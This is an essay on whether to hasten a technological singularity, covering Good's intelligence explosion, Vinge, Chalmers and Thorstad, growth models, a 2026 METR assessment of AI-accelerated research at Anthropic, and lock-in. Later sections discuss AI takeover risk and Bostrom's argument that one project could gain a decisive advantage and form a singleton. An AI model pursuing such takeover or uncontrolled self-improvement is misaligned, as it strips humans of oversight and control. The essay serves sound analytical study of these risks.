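# Whether to hasten a technological singularity when its outcome is deeply uncertain

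## What a singularity is and what it means to hasten one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence begins to drive change, and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Some philosophers doubt that one will ever happen. Those who expect one disagree about which technology will cause it, how long it will last, and whether humanity will benefit or perish. Given these disputes, it is an open question whether anyone would be justified in hastening one. The statistician who first set out the argument for a singularity thought in 1965 that hastening it was justified, but he had changed his mind by 1998.

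### Good's ultraintelligent machine

That statistician was I. J. Good, who had broken German codes beside Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Later writers mostly speak of superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Good's argument runs as follows:

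1. Suppose that people succeed in building one ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine is better at it than any human designer.
3. People designed this machine. A better designer could therefore produce a better machine.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats.

Good described an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

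The argument depends heavily on repeated improvement. If the difficulty of finding each new improvement grows faster than the designers' ability, progress slows and no explosion follows. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this kind of doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions for which its defenders have given too little support. When B. V. Bowden remarked on British television that it was easier to make human brains by the usual method than to build a machine equal to one, Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical but said, without offering a calculation, that it could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the cost.

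Good estimated, half in jest, what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. Another writer had put the economist J. M. Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Good valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", and doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of one Keynes to build it. The machine would then be worth a billion times its cost, so on a simple expected-value calculation the project is worthwhile even if its chance of success is only slightly better than one in a billion.

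In the same passage, however, Good admitted that the sign of the value was uncertain, since the human race might become redundant. Let *V* be the size of the prize, *C* the cost, *p* the chance of gaining *V* and *q* the chance of losing as much. The expected value is (*p* − *q*)*V* − *C*. Because *C* is tiny beside *V*, whether the expected value is positive depends almost entirely on whether *p* is larger than *q*, and the size of the prize has no bearing on that.

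Good nonetheless favored haste. His chapter opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would appear before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

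Good reversed his view in a biographical note he wrote at 82. Barrat, who was given a copy by Good's former assistant, describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good wrote that he now suspected "extinction" should replace "survival" in his opening sentence, because he believed international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. This reason concerns how states behave and does not change the argument about machine design. It shows how much the case for haste can depend on a judgement about politics.

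### Vinge and the limits of prediction

Good described a runaway process without using the word "singularity", which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge attached to the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) traced the word to John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technology bringing history towards "some essential singularity". Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Writers have since given the word several other senses.

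Vinge's most influential claim is that prediction fails at the singularity, where "our models must be discarded". He argued by analogy. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, one generation at a time. People can test them in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Something that could run such tests much faster still would be to people roughly what people are to other animals, and animals cannot forecast human affairs. Vinge conceded that he had only analogies. They make it plausible that prediction would fail, but they cannot establish how completely.

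The claim is also compatible with knowing something about the outcome. *What is the Singularity?*, published on the futurist website Transpolitica, compares the situation with a nuclear bomb wired to a radioactive source that decays at random. Nobody can tell when the bomb will go off, but it will clearly do great damage. Similarly, a person might be confident that a singularity would change nearly everything and still have no idea what would replace the present world.

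Vinge thought that a singularity would happen if it was possible. He allowed that it might not be, for instance because single neurons do far more computing than most researchers suppose. But he argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He still thought that people would set the initial conditions, as a small disturbance sets off an avalanche, although he admitted that the right nudge might not be obvious. On this view, people cannot prevent a singularity that is possible, but when and how it arrives remain at least partly open.

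### The routes

A route is the technology through which greater-than-human intelligence first arises, and Vinge listed four. Engineers might build superhumanly intelligent computers, which is the route most people have in mind and the one Good described. Large computer networks and their users might come to act as a single superhuman intelligence. Interfaces between computers and people might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

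Later discussion adds whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer model of a particular brain so that it thinks as that brain did. The engineers copy a mind, so in principle they need not work out how to design one, as they must with ordinary AI. Good had already estimated that a similar project, simulating every neuron in a human brain, might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron.

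Transpolitica points out that progress on each route can make further progress easier, since better computers help to design better computers and people with enhanced brains could devise further enhancements. Progress on one route can also speed up another, as when a more powerful computer helps with research in genetics. Someone who hastens one route may therefore hasten its rivals too.

A trajectory is broader than a route. It is the course the world takes during and after the transition, including its speed, the number of leading powers and the values that prevail. Two singularities could arise by the same route, such as AI, but follow very different trajectories. In one, a single state might control the first system, while in the other, a dozen companies might field comparable systems within a month.

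### Shaping a singularity and hastening it

Singularitarianism is the view that a singularity is likely to happen soon and that people should act deliberately so that it benefits humanity or at least does no harm. These two claims do not imply that people should hasten a singularity. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as that an early singularity would be safer than a late one, or that the losses from waiting are too great to bear. A person may accept both claims and conclude that the best deliberate action is to slow progress toward a singularity.

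Several people who took the prospect of a singularity seriously have tried to influence how it turns out. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur and that its aim was to make the consequences good. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. Their recommendations aim to make a controlled explosion more likely relative to an uncontrolled one. Some early singularitarians, by contrast, planned to bring the singularity about sooner.

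Hastening means acting to make a singularity, or one route to it, arrive earlier than it otherwise would. The term covers at least three different acts, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

One way to hasten a singularity is to speed up all scientific research. If a government doubled its spending on every branch of science, and the money sped up each field about equally, then AI, brain scanning, genetics and the defences against their dangers would all arrive sooner, in about the same order.

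Hastening can also mean speeding up one route to a singularity relative to the others. A foundation that funds only better brain scanners does this, and it may change which technology gets there first even if the date hardly moves. Vinge, for example, wanted researchers to recognise the amplification of human intelligence as a path to the singularity, and he suggested projects to advance it, such as admitting teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments. He did not ask for cuts to AI research. He had hoped this path would prove clearly safer than AI, but reported with regret that he could not say it was.

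The remaining way to hasten a singularity is to launch a finished system earlier. Suppose a laboratory has built a superintelligent machine and its engineers ask for another year of tests, but the director switches it on now. This does not speed up science in general. The director gives up a year of testing to get the machine's effects, good or bad, a year sooner.

An argument for one of these acts may not support another. Someone who believes that emulated brains would be safer than AI has a reason to fund the scanners but not to skip the tests. Someone who thinks that science in general makes people healthier and richer has a case for the larger science budget, but that case does not settle whether AI or brain emulation should come first. How much an act hastens the event also matters. If a rival laboratory would have launched a similar machine three weeks later, the director has hastened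 it by only three weeks.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and whose lives count

A gambler with a fair die faces ordinary risk. The chance of a six is one in six, so if a throw costs £1 and a six pays £12, the average return is £2 and the bet is a good one over many throws. A loaded die is harder because the gambler does not know the odds at first, but can estimate them from repeated throws. For example, 200 sixes in 600 throws suggest a chance of about one in three.

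Uncertainty is deep when people do not have, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the list of possible outcomes or the values by which to rank them. A gambler would face deep uncertainty with a die that can be thrown only once and whose faces nobody has seen. The gambler would have no past throws to learn from and could not list what might come up, and two gamblers who did see a face might disagree about whether it was a prize or a penalty.

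A singularity raises all of these difficulties. There is no earlier case from which to calculate a frequency. Good, a statistician, remarked in a discussion of memory that estimating the probabilities of events that have never occurred takes serious theory even in simple cases. Any list of outcomes is incomplete if Vinge is right about the limits of foresight. As for values, Vinge suspected that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate, unchanging minds, whereas future minds might merge, divide and copy themselves.

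Some of the possible outcomes are nevertheless known. Vinge named physical human extinction as one possibility, and thought it might not be the most frightening, given how people treat animals. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A plague that killed everybody would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a permanent worldwide tyranny, even if billions of people lived under it.

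How heavily such a risk should weigh against the benefits of an early singularity depends partly on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, an act matters only for its effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the act. On the impersonal view, possible future lives count too, including those that will exist only if people now act in a certain way.

Suppose that a delay of twenty years would halve the chance that a singularity ends in extinction. Vinge counted immortality among the best things a singularity could bring, and many people alive today would die without it during the delay. Someone who holds the person-affecting view would weigh their loss against the improved chances of those who live to see the singularity. Someone who holds the impersonal view would also count all the generations who would never be born if humanity died out. There could be so many of them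 that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might outweigh everything the living could lose by waiting.

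## Concepts and growth data: one event or several trajectories

A singularity can be hastened only if the word refers to something definite that could arrive sooner. Writers have used it to mean steady acceleration, a limit on foresight and a chain reaction among machines, and only some of these have a date that someone could bring forward.

### Rival meanings of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of the Singularity Institute, sorted the meanings of "singularity" into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007). The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technology improves faster and faster because each advance helps produce the next, and that this progress mostly follows smooth exponential curves. Its bolder members use the curves to predict when particular technologies will arrive. The event-horizon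 school follows Vinge on the limits of prediction, and the intelligence-explosion school follows Good on machines that design better machines.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the schools' moderate claims can all be true, but their bold versions contradict each other. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, to 2099 assumes that machines smarter than people will neither speed up progress nor make it unpredictable.

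Only the intelligence-explosion school describes something with a beginning. Its feedback loop has a point at which machines start to contribute more to their own improvement than people do, and a person could try to bring that point forward. Exponential growth proceeds at the same percentage every year, so no year differs in kind from the one before. A limit on foresight has a position, but it moves with the forecaster, since somebody living in 2035 can see further into the 2040s than somebody living in 2005 could.

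Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, counted nine meanings of "singularity" in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2010). Some overlap with Yudkowsky's schools. Others include a phase transition to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by too much complexity, infinite progress in a finite time, and an inflexion point, when growth starts to slow down. Two people could therefore agree that "the singularity" will come in 2045 but expect opposite things to happen afterwards.

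The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case step by step in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
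3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

The second premise requires an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be improved again and again. Programming may be such a method, but ordinary human reproduction is not. Chalmers relied on a proportionality thesis for the third premise, namely that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build better ones, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban.

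Chalmers's argument is compatible with a slow transition. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon" within decades, so decades might separate AI from AI++. He also described a much faster case, in which a machine takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor repeats the improvement. The design times are two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many generations would take four years in total. Chalmers accepted that physical limits would cut the series short. Because he made every step conditional on the absence of defeaters, his argument also allows for people stopping between steps.

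Thorstad objects that Chalmers gave very little support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers's main example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person and produced a computer, while the average person produced nothing important. This single observation comes from the first years of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been as intelligent as he was but unable to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability may not rise together.

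### An argument for dropping the concept

Some critics would drop the concept altogether. Their most systematic argument is that a technological singularity must be literal, metaphorical or nonsense. If it is literal, it resembles the infinite density that equations give for the centre of a black hole, or the infinite speed that a simple formula gives for water directly above a plughole. Such infinities appear in theory but probably never in nature. If it is metaphorical, meaning only that technology will transform human life, its supporters rely on exponential trends, but the same data also fit an S-shaped logistic curve that levels off. If it is neither, claims about it are meaningless and untestable.

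A model that predicts a literal singularity can still be useful. A formula that gives infinite speed above a plughole is still right that the water speeds up towards the middle. Similarly, a model in which intelligence becomes infinite after eighteen months is wrong about the eighteenth month but may be right about the tenth. The important question is how far growth gets before something stops it, and knowing that infinite growth is impossible is not enough to answer it.

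The point about logistic curves is stronger, because exponential and logistic growth look almost the same in their early stages. But a logistic curve has a ceiling, and nobody knows where this one would be. If machine intelligence levelled off at a thousand times its present level, the critics would be right about the shape of the curve, but the world would still change beyond recognition. Good and Chalmers also based their arguments on the ability of machines to design better machines, not on trends.

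A claim about the singularity becomes testable, and so meaningful, once someone specifies a quantity, a rate of growth and a threshold. Thorstad states the hypothesis this way in order to argue that it is false. The trilemma is therefore a good reason to stop using the word "singularity" in forecasts without these details, but not to stop asking whether machines might soon improve themselves quickly. Its defenders accept that superhuman machines remain possible even if the word is dropped.

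### How feedback produces different kinds of growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on the strength of the feedback:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*k*

Here *I* is the level of intelligence, *t* is time, *c* sets the overall pace, and *k* measures how strongly current intelligence affects further progress. If *I* starts at 1 and *c* is 0.1, the solutions are as follows.

| *k* | *I* after 5 units of time | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
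|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 12.25 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | 1,024 | diverges |
| 2 | 2.00 | diverges | – | – |

When *k* is below 1, intelligence keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. When *k* is 1, growth is exponential. When *k* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic: the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and *I* becomes infinite at the finite time 1/(*c*(*k* − 1)), which is 10 when *k* = 2. In practice, some limit would prevent this.

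The rows for 1 and 1.1 show why short records are weak evidence about long-run growth. After ten units of time the two curves differ by about 5%, which a modest measurement error could hide. By time 100 the curve for 1 has reached about 22,000, while the curve for 1.1 has no finite value.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained what determines *k*. He defined the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the design effort going into it, which he called optimisation power, divided by its recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that a system does its own design work and its effort grows in proportion to its intelligence. Then *k* is 1 if each further unit of intelligence is equally hard to gain, 0.5 if the difficulty rises with the square root of intelligence, and 2 if the difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence.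 Bostrom's main illustration uses the last assumption and, as Thorstad reports, has intelligence doubling in 7.5 months, growing a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becoming infinite at 18 months.

The value of *k* also depends on the unit of measurement. If a machine's computing power grows exponentially and its chess rating rises by a fixed number of points with each doubling of that power, the rating grows linearly over time. A claim that "intelligence" is growing exponentially therefore means little without a way to measure intelligence.

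### One project or a whole economy

The equation's single *I* could stand for the ability of one machine or the combined ability of every machine in the world. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

Yudkowsky expected a local explosion. A small project might find the right design for a self-improving machine, which might then go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours, before anyone else could respond. He drew on human evolution. A human brain is only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only people have travelled to the Moon. A modest change in design can therefore make an enormous difference in what a mind can do. Natural selection made that change without being able to redesign itself, whereas a machine could redesign itself as it improved.

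Hanson thought that growth would spread through the whole economy. In his experience, progress came from many small innovations made by different people, who copied, bought and sold each other's work. A project that refused to trade would have to match all the others combined. He accepted that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in weeks or months, but he doubted that one team could leave the rest behind. He also read the evolutionary record differently, suggesting that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on what they learned.

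Much of the disagreement was about whether useful improvements move between projects. Yudkowsky argued that two machines with different designs might be unable to use each other's mental contents, so a leader would gain little by trading and its rivals could not easily catch up. Hanson expected common standards to develop, as they have in other industries. If Hanson was right, the transition depends on the rest of the economy and no single laboratory can hasten it by much, whereas if Yudkowsky was right, one laboratory's decision could fix the date for everybody.

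In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguish three possible feedback loops. In a software loop, AI systems develop better algorithms and training methods, which produce better AI systems on existing chips. In a chip-technology loop, AI systems also design better chips. In a chip-production loop, they also build and run more of the factories, mines and power stations that chips require.

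The loops run at different speeds. A better algorithm can take effect as soon as it is installed, while a new chip has to be manufactured, and a new factory takes years to build. The Forethought researchers therefore expected the software loop to start first. They also thought it was the most likely to concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs little beyond an existing laboratory and its data centre. A loop that includes chip production needs suppliers and industrial capacity in many places, so more countries would probably share in it. If they are right, Yudkowsky and Hanson may have described different loops, and the world might pass through both.

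### What the history of growth shows

Economists have tried to estimate *k* from the history of the human population and economy. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer reasoned that more people have more ideas, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. He therefore assumed that technology grows at a rate proportional to population. He also assumed that for most of history population grew until food ran short, so better technology soon meant more people. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the equation above with *k* = 2.

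Kremer compared this model with estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The growth rate rose with population for almost the whole period, from a minute fraction of a percent a year to about 2% in the 1960s. He also used a natural experiment: rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the joined continents of Europe, Asia and Africa. By about 1500 the largest region had the most advanced technology and the others followed roughly in order of size, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The ranking fits the model, but there were only five regions, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

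In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted population data with a hyperbolic curve that became infinite in November 2026. The trend later broke, and Thorstad uses the case as a warning. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Families had fewer children as they became richer, which ended the link between better technology and more people. A defender of the singularity can reply that AI might restore the link, because a richer society can run as many copies of a program as its chips allow. This is a theoretical reason why hyperbolic growth could return, and the population data do not test it.

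Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*, found that a combination of three exponential growth modes could describe estimates of world output over two million years well. The economy doubled about every quarter of a million years in the hunting mode and about every nine hundred years in the farming mode. Growth in the industrial mode was roughly a hundred times faster than in the farming mode. In each of the first two modes, the economy grew a few hundredfold before the next mode took over. If the pattern continued, Hanson thought, a new mode might appear within a century, and the economy might then double in days or weeks. He called the evidence for this weak, and three modes do provide only two transitions from which to predict a third.

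David Roodman returned to a single curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He fitted a growth equation with random shocks to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019, so the model produced a range of possible futures. The best fit had a *k* of about 1.55, and output became infinite in 2047 in the median simulation. Roodman did not offer this as a forecast. Growth since the 1970s had been slower than his model would have predicted, and when he let the modeled economy use up natural resources, it could collapse as well as explode. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than a century of fairly steady growth makes it look.

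Much the same history therefore fits either one accelerating process or a series of separate jumps. The difference matters for hastening, because on Hanson's account the next transition would be the third of its kind and others might follow, while on Roodman's there is a single process, under way for twelve thousand years. The data are too poor to show which account is right. Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so economists estimate it largely by multiplying a guessed population by an income per person close to subsistence. A curve fitted to these estimates partly reflects the assumptions behind them.

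### Thorstad's objections and the replies to them

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow as fast as an intelligence explosion requires. One is that the claim that growth will remain exponential or hyperbolic over several orders of magnitude is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. The other four describe ways in which growth tends to slow down.

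Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and points out that the growing difficulty comes from the pond, so machines would face it as well as people.

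A single bottleneck can hold back a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the program will never run more than ten times faster. Physical limits also tighten as circuits shrink. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms wide, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

Finally, intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and few people would accept that they have.

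Defenders' replies vary in strength. On bottlenecks, they can point out that if progress could speed up only tenfold, laboratories could still make ten years' progress in one. That would be too fast for most governments to follow, even if the next year were no faster. Thorstad argues against the prospect of growth over many orders of magnitude, but a singularity in the broader sense of change too fast or strange to foresee could need much less.

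The argument from harder ideas is also weaker against Bostrom than Thorstad suggests. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more *unit* of capability, while the eighteenfold figure is the increase in effort per *doubling*, and each doubling adds more units than the last. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while effort rose only eighteenfold, so the effort per added transistor fell steeply. If capability were measured in transistors and design effort grew in proportion to their number, the historical figures would give a *k* of about 1.8. Bostrom's assumption gives 2, and any *k* above 1 produces hyperbolic growth.

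Thorstad's case is strongest, however, on the difference between transistor counts and intelligence. If performance rises by a fixed number of points with each doubling of transistors, the effort needed for each point went up eighteenfold over the same years, just as he says. The dispute therefore depends on how much a gain in performance helps AI research. A slightly higher chess rating does not help anybody design a chip, but a few more points on a programming test might allow a system to take over work that had needed a trained engineer. Studies of chess or weather forecasting cannot show whether this happens, so the evidence has to come from the laboratories where AI systems now do research.

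### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Early measurements showed little sign of it. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran trials in which experienced open-source programmers worked with or without AI tools. As METR (2026) recalled in a February update, programmers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025. In a later round, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error included zero effect. METR thought the true gain could be much larger, because the programmers and tasks that benefited most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

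By April 2026 there were clearer signs that AI systems themselves were improving faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The paper attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique may speed up progress only once, so this result alone does not establish that AI was contributing to its own development.

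The best evidence on feedback comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic made a case about automated research in a February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it. The survey behind it was small and coarsely worded, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

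Anthropic then gave METR about eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress at the old pace in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause.

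METR's overall judgement was less exact than the index. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR put the true speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times, and that its best guess was that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present gain. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

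Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. The twofold figure is a careful estimate by independent people who saw the data, but it deserves less confidence than a published experiment until others can see the data too.

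The redactions are also relevant to the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Anthropic said it had removed information that could accelerate other developers. If the information could do that, improvements can move between projects, as Hanson expected. But Anthropic is trying to stop them from moving, and no outsider can use its best models, which is closer to the situation Yudkowsky described.

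Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in progress implies a much larger speed-up for the people doing the research. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. New ideas are also harder to find once the easy ones have been found, which raises the figure to around ten.

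Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, which is close to Cotra's result. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's earlier trials had shown that programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Cotra also assumed that AI caused the acceleration and worked backwards to the amount of help required. Her calculation is most useful for showing that progress grows much less than research labour does. On her assumptions, ten times the labour only doubles progress.

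*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes*, introduces a formal model of whether feedback can keep itself going despite such losses. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the software loop into stages, each of which could be strong or weak. Better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort unless a shortage of chips for experiments holds it back. More effort then produces better AI.

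Davidson thought the METR findings were strong evidence for the first stage, since a moderate improvement in the models had greatly increased useful labour. They were weaker evidence for the second. A doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the view that limited chips prevent any gain from labour, but a chip shortage could still appear later. He changed his view of the third stage only slightly. He now expected full automation of AI research much sooner, but was only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards, which he said "could go either way". METR had seen no sign of significant bottlenecks, but its analysis of them is redacted.

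In a newsletter, thezvi reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecasting project, now has a baseline scenario with the intelligence explosion in 2027, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Thezvi also warns that many people had overreacted to a single report, and that the world might still look mostly normal in 2029.

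Steady progress appears as a straight line on an index of this kind, and Anthropic's line became about twice as steep around October 2025. If it now stays at the new slope, the change will resemble one of Hanson's shifts from a slower growth mode to a faster one. If it keeps getting steeper, *k* in the growth equation is above 1, provided that a straight line on the index represents exponential growth. If it flattens, Thorstad will have been right about bottlenecks. A single bend, a year old and based partly on unreleased models, is consistent with all three outcomes. Training compute also kept growing throughout, so nobody has yet observed the software loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

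### What there is to hasten

The evidence makes a purely smooth future less likely than it seemed in 2024, when Thorstad could reasonably say that nobody had shown AI improving AI quickly. But it does not show that everything is heading towards a single break. In its documents, Anthropic sets an important threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, and Cotra believes the company has already crossed it. Full automation of AI research would be a different threshold, and superintelligence another. A self-sustaining chip industry might come years later or not at all.

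The number of breaks affects what hastening can do. The growth equation has only one quantity, so a push can change only the date. If *I* starts at 1.1 instead of 1, every later level arrives between 0.9 and 1 units of time sooner, whether *k* is 0.5, 1 or 2. If the world worked like this, it would make sense to talk of hastening the singularity as one event, and a model with a single launch date would capture most of the decision.

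When there are several loops, strengthening one can change the order of events. A company that hands its research to AI systems strengthens the software loop, in which a few laboratories may pull ahead while the supply of chips hardly changes. A government that pays for chip factories in ten countries strengthens the production loop, which may give more countries the hardware to take part by the time the software is ready. Both would say they were hastening the singularity, but the company makes a large lead for one developer more likely and the government makes it less likely. The difference would be greater if such a lead could become permanent.

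## Theory and history: does the first route fix what follows

Many writers on the singularity assume that the first route or actor to succeed will determine the lasting character of the future. If so, the order of arrival matters far more than the date, and a foundation that funds brain scanners may be choosing the world's values for a million years. But if the assumption is wrong, later events will gradually erase the effects of a good or bad start.

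The weak form of the claim is that the first arrival shifts the odds. For example, a free society might be more likely if a democracy builds the first superintelligence than if a dictatorship does. The strong form is that the first arrival determines the outcome, and nothing anyone does afterwards makes much difference. Either form gives people a reason to care about what comes first, and under the strong form they also get no second chance if they choose badly.

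*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in in a way that covers both forms. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if people had good reason to be unsure of its long-run state before then and much less reason afterwards. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree, and the feature may keep changing within narrow limits. The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, which is a version of the weak form because two-thirds of the variance would remain.

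The first route to succeed can also soon lose its importance. If emulated brains came first and built a superintelligent AI two years later, the AI would probably shape more of what followed. The emulations would still have mattered because they influenced who built the AI and for what purpose. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises Bostrom's view that a project using any route other than AI would probably have to be large, whereas a small team might finish an AI if most of the necessary ideas were already public. So the route affects the future partly by affecting who is in charge when it succeeds.

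### From a short lead to a single power

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known argument for something close to the strong form. It concerns a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The argument runs:

1. One project begins a rapid rise in capability before its rivals do.
2. It gets far ahead of them before they reach the same stage.
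3. It uses its advantage to stop them from catching up.
4. The result is a singleton, a world with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent threats to its own position.

The second step depends on how a lead in time turns into a lead in capability. The examples here use the growth equation from the previous section, with *I* starting at 1 and *c* at 0.1, and assume that a follower repeats the leader's progress exactly one unit of time later. When *k* is 1, the leader is always about 10.5% more capable. When *k* is 0.5, its lead shrinks from about 10% at time 1 to less than 2% at time 100. When *k* is 2, the leader is twice as capable as the follower at time 9 and eleven times as capable at time 9.9.

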